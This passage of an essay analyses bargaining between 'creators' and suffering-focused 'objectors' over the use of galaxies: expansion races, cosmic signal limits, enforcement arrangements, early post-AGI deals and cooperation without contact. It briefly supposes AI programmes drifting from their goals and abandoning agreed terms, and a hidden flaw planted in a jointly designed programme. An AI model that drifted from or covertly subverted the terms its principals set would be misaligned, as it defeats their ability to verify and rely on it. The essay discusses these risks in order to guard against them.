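Parties that care about suffering may also enter negotiations with less to bargain with. If taking care slows settlement, careless groups will claim more of the universe. Suppose a careless group and a careful group each start with one galaxy. The careless group doubles its holdings each period, while the careful group grows by 90 percent. After 30 periods, the careless group has about 1.1 billion galaxies and the careful group about 230 million. A suffering-focused group that does not want to settle space at all would fall even further behind. Forethought raises the broader worry that evolutionary forces, rather than deliberate choice, might determine the long-term future.

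One reply is that a group can postpone care until it has finished expanding. It could send out the same fast machines as its rivals and decide later how to use the galaxies they reach. A suffering-focused group could claim galaxies to keep them empty or to trade them for better treatment of minds elsewhere. This works unless rapid expansion requires creating minds that suffer.

Competition may also favor some altruistic traits. Forethought notes that people who care about the distant future have more reason to save, and perhaps to have more children, so their values could spread. But patient people can have selfish or misguided aims, and if the most important decisions are made early and have lasting effects, slow growth will come too late to influence them. An early agreement on shares could therefore protect careful groups before their rivals pull ahead.

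If care takes few resources, even a small share can secure a lot of it. When the objector held 20 galaxies, it had more than enough to trade for the creator filling the whole universe carefully. Five galaxies would be just enough, because the creator scores 95 with or without the trade. With 2 galaxies, the objector could trade for care in 40 of the 100, and would score −64 instead of −98. If a threat then took those last 2 galaxies, the objector would have nothing left to trade and would score −100.

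## Checking and enforcing an agreement across cosmic distances

An objector that trades its last galaxies for a promise of care has nothing left to withhold if the creator breaks the promise. It needs a way to detect and respond to a breach, and both are harder for agreements about use than for borders. An owner would almost certainly notice settlers arriving in its galaxy. But a forbidden simulation may run inside a private computer that also does permitted work, and the computer gives off much the same heat either way. A pact to leave galaxies idle is easier to check because large-scale use of starlight would change how a galaxy looks from far away, though a few hidden machines might go unnoticed.

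Owners also have a reason to cheat, since in the prisoner's dilemma of use each gains by running its own galaxies whatever the other does. In the example of the two owners with 50 galaxies each and a ratio of 1.5, with scores counted in points per year, each scores 0 while both keep the pact. An owner who secretly breaks it scores 50 a year until the neighbour finds out and starts using its own galaxies, after which both score −25. If the pact would otherwise have lasted T years and discovery takes D years, cheating pays when 50D is greater than 25(T − D), or when D is more than a third of T. A pact meant to last 10 billion years can therefore survive even if news of a breach takes 100 million years to arrive, but not if the news never arrives.

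### How often distant parties could confer

Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies about 110 million light-years across that includes the Milky Way. Each galaxy would transmit digital representatives. The most distant would take 55 million years to arrive, and the congress's decisions would take another 55 million years to travel back, so a round of negotiation would last about 110 million years. If the parts of the supercluster stayed in contact for 10¹² years, they could hold about 10,000 rounds. Tomasik notes that this estimate ignores the expansion of space during the talks and that the true number may be lower.

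The expansion of the universe limits how many rounds Tomasik's congress could complete. Gravity holds galaxies and clusters together, but the space between them grows, and in the standard model of cosmology dark energy makes it grow ever faster. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a signal sent today can never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. Each round uses up 110 million light-years of that distance, measured on today's scale, so there is room for at most 150 rounds. Each round would also take longer than the last. Distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years, so about half the rounds would take place in the next 12 billion years, and only about one would be left after 84 billion years.

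This calculation assumes that the supercluster drifts apart with the rest of space, which simulations largely support. *SLOW IV* (Seidel, Dolag and colleagues, 2024) simulated the nearby universe 119 billion years into the future to see which matter stays together. The region that will collapse around the Virgo Cluster, at the supercluster's center, now extends at most about 42 million light-years from the cluster. The Milky Way is about 50 million light-years from the cluster, so it lies outside that region. *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure* (Nagamine and Loeb) likewise found that the expansion will pull our Local Group of galaxies away from Virgo.

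Ord estimates that the Local Group, which includes the Milky Way, will lose contact with even its nearest neighbours in about 150 billion years. *Future Evolution of Structure in an Accelerating Universe* puts this at a cosmic age of 175 billion years, or about 161 billion years from now. Both figures are far below Tomasik's 10¹² years. Contact with more distant places will end sooner. According to *The expanding universe* (2017), anything now at least 92 million light-years away will be out of reach when the universe is 100 billion years old.

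Parties inside the Local Group face no such deadline, because gravity will keep its galaxies together. Within the Milky Way, a round would take about 100,000 years. Signal strength is a smaller problem than cosmic expansion. Tomasik cites an estimate that a 22-terawatt radio signal is detectable 720 light-years away, and the range grows with the square root of the power. A transmitter would need about 130 billion terawatts, roughly 1/3,000 of the sun's output, to reach 55 million light-years directly. Probes could also relay weaker signals.

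All these limits depend on dark energy staying constant, which is now in some doubt. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent measurements of how galaxies are distributed. Combined with other data, these appear to show dark energy changing over time, but astronomers can't yet tell whether the cause is new physics or systematic errors. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) argues that dark energy is decaying. In one model it examines, the universe may eventually stop expanding and collapse. Regions that would be separated forever under the standard model might then stay in contact or regain it. An agreement should therefore not rely on either permanent contact or permanent separation.

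### Four ways to keep the terms

Because later talks will be slow and infrequent, the parties have to decide how much to settle in advance and whom to trust locally. Tomasik discusses four arrangements, which the parties could combine.

| Arrangement | What it requires | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the territory before the first probes leave | Everyone able to launch probes signs, and their descendants keep the terms | Settlers turn up in another party's territory, but forbidden uses at home may never show |
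| Send one jointly designed programme everywhere | Every party can check the design, and the copies stay true to it | Copies start to disagree, but a flaw they all share stays hidden |
| Mix the parties in every region | Each party is strong enough locally to resist the others | Local residents notice quickly, but other regions may notice only that one party has fallen silent |
| Send inspectors | Hosts let them in, let them search and let them report | Inspectors report a breach or stop reporting |

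#### Agreeing before the first probes leave

Tomasik thinks the universe is easiest to divide at the beginning, when all the parties are still close enough together to negotiate quickly and inspect one another's launch sites. The pressure to hurry comes from rivals who might launch first. Cosmic expansion adds little to it. By Ord's figures, about three galaxies a year become unreachable, so in a thousand years of talks they would lose about 3,000 out of more than ten billion.

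The agreement would need to divide the territory and set terms for how it is used. Those terms would have to bind settlers who may never hear from the negotiators again after they leave. Humanity's descendants would have to negotiate separately with any aliens they met.

#### Sending one programme everywhere

The parties could instead design a single compromise "payload", as Tomasik calls it, and have every probe carry it. In the bargain between the creator and the objector, the payload might fill every galaxy carefully. Nobody could gain by grabbing extra territory, because the same thing would happen there whoever arrived first. The parties could also examine the design before launch, which is easier than examining billions of galaxies afterwards. But they would have to be sure nobody had hidden a flaw in the design, since every copy would contain it.

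Tomasik doubts that complex AI systems can reliably preserve their goals while they learn and change over billions of years. Even if each galaxy's programme had only a one-in-a-million chance of abandoning the agreement in any million years, about 1 percent would have done so after 10 billion years, which is 10 million out of a billion galaxies. Each galaxy could keep many copies of its programme and repair any that differed from the majority. This would catch random faults, but it would not help if experience gradually changed all the copies in the same way. A change could also correct a mistake. A programme might learn that some simulated creatures can suffer after all, and a rule that prevented it from acting on this would preserve the original mistake.

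#### Mixing the parties

If creators and objectors lived in every galaxy in about the same proportions, they could watch one another and respond to breaches without waiting for distant help. Most compromises could then be local. But neither side would get a galaxy run entirely on its own principles.

The local balance may also be hard to keep. In the earlier example of competing settlers, the careless group ended up nearly five times as large as the careful one, so the parties would need limits on growth as well as on resource use. Tomasik asks whether other regions could confirm that one party had wiped out another in some galaxy, let alone send a police force in time. The winners might keep transmitting reassuring messages in the victims' name.

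#### Sending inspectors

The congress could send representatives of every party back to each galaxy to check whether its owner was keeping the terms. Tomasik worries that the owner could destroy the representatives. The owner might have to prove at the next congress that it had not interfered, but he is not sure anyone could verify the proof.

An owner might cooperate and let inspectors examine computers at random. If 1 percent of the computers run forbidden simulations, 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one computer in a million does, inspectors will need about 3 million checks for the same confidence. An objector who wants as few simulations as possible can accept this, because the breaches that escape notice are small. Random inspection offers little to an objector who wants no simulations anywhere and considers one hidden simulation as bad as a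 galaxy full of them. Thorough inspection also gives outsiders access to everything the owner computes, which many owners would resist even if they were running nothing forbidden.

Ord points out that an inspector who must report to Earth can travel only half as far as one who never has to, because a signal sent from any farther away could never get back. Half the radius encloses an eighth of the volume, so about seven-eighths of the galaxies that people could settle are too far away for anyone there to send even one report to Earth. Only parties already living near those galaxies could check on them.

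### Whether to bind the parties early

People who commit to an agreement before expansion know less than their descendants will. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) asks whether some deals are still worth making before or early in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development. The argument for early deals is that some gains depend on nobody knowing who will come out ahead, since a side that has already won has no reason to insure the loser.

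In the essay's example, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If both value resources logarithmically, the gamble is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units, since the logarithm of 100 is halfway between those of 1 and 10,000. An agreement to split the resources evenly would give each 5,000. But if one side came to believe its chance of winning was above about 92 percent, it would refuse the split. Forethought adds that a world with two powers would have more moral diversity and more room for moral trade than a world with one.

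The example assumes that neither power minds what the other does with its share. Suppose instead that each subtracts k times the logarithm of its rival's resources from its own score. The gain from splitting evenly instead of gambling then shrinks from 3.91 to 3.91(1 − k). Half the gain remains if k is 0.5 and none if k is 1, and above 1 both powers would rather gamble on everything than share. An early deal about ownership therefore helps powers with mild objections, but those with strong objections also need terms on how resources are used.

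Uncertainty about values can also make such terms easier to agree on. Forethought suggests that people could make deals that depend on which theory of consciousness turns out to be right after much more research, with an AI system that both sides trust as the judge. For example, a creator and an objector might disagree about whether simulated animals feel anything. They could agree now that the creator will screen out suffering if the animals are found to feel it, and that the objector will drop its complaint if they are not. If they waited for the finding, the side it went against would have no reason to sign.

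The main argument against early deals is that people may give away the future before they understand it. In the 1990s the Russian government gave all citizens vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and knowing little about shares, quickly sold their vouchers for very little to insiders who became extremely rich. People who sign away galaxies could make the same mistake on a larger scale, and might be unable to recover the loss. They might also bind themselves to moral views that they would reject after more thought.

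The other difficulty is enforcement, since no higher authority can compel a great power. Forethought considers several possibilities:

- **Balanced growth.** The powers expand at the same rate, and each retaliates if the other pulls ahead. This works only if they can see each other's strength and no single betrayal can be decisive. A power could develop the most dangerous technologies in secret.
- **Self-commitment.** Each side hands some control to AI systems that will punish breaches, including its own side's. The other side still has to verify that these systems do what their owner claims.
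- **A joint enforcer.** The powers build an impartial force, run by AI systems that both helped to design. Capturing it would be an enormous prize, so it would have to be very hard to tamper with.

Retaliation may also be unsuitable for a party focused on reducing suffering if the punishment would create suffering, as carrying out some threats would. Balanced growth may require each side to remain vulnerable to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty to keep both sides vulnerable, whereas Drexler hopes for systems that make everyone safe from attack.

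Forethought's suggested safeguards include tests of whether the signers understand the deal, a cap of perhaps 10 percent on the share of their future resources people can commit, and rules for cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when made. A deal could also expire or come up for review, as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 could after 30 years. But as the date approached, each side might race to strengthen its position, and the stronger side might then demand most of the gains.

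One possible safeguard would limit early deals to who owns resources and leave out how they may be used. This would prevent people from locking in their present moral opinions, but it would also exclude the only terms that could satisfy a strong objector. Forethought separately mentions restricting uses that others regard as serious wrongs, which would suit the objector better. A reasonable middle course is to commit early to precautions that sacrifice little by anyone's values, such as screening out lives of agony, and to leave disputed questions open for as long as revised terms can still reach the settlers.

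Forethought considers early deals between great powers the most promising kind but also the hardest to achieve, and is "more hopeful than not" that they could be enforced. That hope seems more justified for agreements about ownership, which satellites can monitor, than for agreements about what happens inside computers.

### Regions that can never exchange a signal

The expansion of the universe has carried most galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field so far away that nothing happening there today will ever be visible from here, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). People who care only about their own region can ignore those galaxies, but a suffering-focused party cannot, because any suffering there is just as bad even though it is too far away to inspect or prevent.

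The prospect of separation also weakens agreements between regions that are still in touch. Once an owner knows that its neighbour cannot learn of its conduct in time to respond, it can run forbidden simulations without penalty. A neighbour who expects this has less reason to keep the pact in the round before, and the same reasoning could unravel the pact back to its first round. Before separating, the parties would need to set up something that keeps working without outside pressure, such as a joint programme or a local balance of power.

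#### Cooperating without contact

Oesterheld argues that parties with no contact might still cooperate if they reason alike. He adapts a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which 20 people each choose privately whether to cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which gives the chooser $5. Each player gets $5 if everyone defects and $38 if everyone cooperates. Defecting earns a player $5 more whatever the others do, but a player who knows that the others think similarly can treat their own choice as evidence about what the others will choose. If cooperating makes a player expect each of the others to be at least 14 percentage points more likely to cooperate, the expected gain exceeds the $5 the player gives up by not defecting.

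The same reasoning could apply to civilisations that will never meet. Suppose creators control 100 galaxies in one region, and objectors control 100 in another that is permanently out of reach. Each group cares about what happens in both regions. As before, filling a galaxy plainly is worth 1 to the creators and −1 to the objectors, and filling it carefully is worth 0.95 to the creators and −0.1 to the objectors.

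| | Objectors fill their galaxies carefully | Objectors leave them empty |
|---|---|---|
| Creators fill their galaxies carefully | Creators 190, objectors −20 | Creators 95, objectors −10 |
| Creators fill their galaxies plainly | Creators 195, objectors −110 | Creators 100, objectors −100 |

The creators score 100 and the objectors −100 if each group does what suits it best in its own region, compared with 190 and −20 if both use all their galaxies carefully. To cooperate, the objectors would have to create people they would rather not create, and they would never learn whether the creators had done their part. On Oesterheld's view, cooperating is worthwhile for the objectors if choosing to do so makes them at least 11 percentage points more confident that the creators will use their galaxies carefully.

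Many decision theorists would reject the argument, because nothing the objectors do can cause the creators to act differently. Those who accept it may still doubt that parties with such different values think similarly enough for it to apply. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, an online essay on Oesterheld's proposal, warns that people may choose rules that favour themselves and assume that everyone else will choose the same ones. A creator might decide, for instance, that the fair rule is for every civilisation to do as it likes at home. The essay suggests a modest rule instead, under which each party helps other value systems a lot when this requires little sacrifice and does not harm them for small gains.

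#### Agreeing on a common goal

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats the problem as a bargain between players who are unsure of one another's values and circumstances. He shows that an outcome is Pareto optimal only if all the cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. To see why, suppose one civilisation could prevent three units of suffering by creating one fewer happy galaxy, while another could create one more happy galaxy at the cost of one unit of suffering. If both did so, there would be two fewer units of suffering and just as many happy galaxies. Such gains remain possible whenever civilisations weigh happy galaxies against suffering differently.

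In the example of the two regions, a sum with equal weights gives a carefully filled galaxy 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 points and plain and empty galaxies zero, so both civilisations should fill their galaxies carefully. They do not have to guess the weights exactly, because careful use is best as long as the objectors' score counts between about a twentieth and 9.5 times as much as the creators'. Above that range, every galaxy should stay empty, and below it, plain use is best.

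Treutlein thinks Nash's bargaining rule is a plausible way for separated players to arrive at the same weights, but it requires them to agree on what would happen if nobody cooperated. The gains from cooperating also depend on how likely each player thinks it is that the others exist. In one of his examples, the gains are roughly proportional to the square of that probability, so halving it cuts them to about a quarter. As with ordinary moral trades, cooperation can harm third parties, such as someone who opposes creating any minds.

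Civilisations might each work out which general norms most others would endorse and follow those, instead of trading with particular strangers. Plausible candidates are respecting boundaries, such as by asking for consent before entering someone's territory, and avoiding harmful effects on outsiders. Working out these norms would take far less computation than simulating other civilisations in detail, but nothing would force anyone to obey them. Nosy preferences also bring the two norms into conflict. If the distress of distant objectors counts as harm, the norm against harmful effects might forbid things that respect for boundaries gives a civilisation the right to do in its own galaxy.

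None of these ideas helps when the two sides want exact opposites, as the creators and objectors do if careful use is impossible. If both sides' values have equal weight, the combined score is zero for every possible universe, so it gives neither side any guidance. If the weights are unequal, maximising the score gives the side with more weight everything it wants. Like Oesterheld's monarchs, the two sides have nothing to trade, however similarly they reason.
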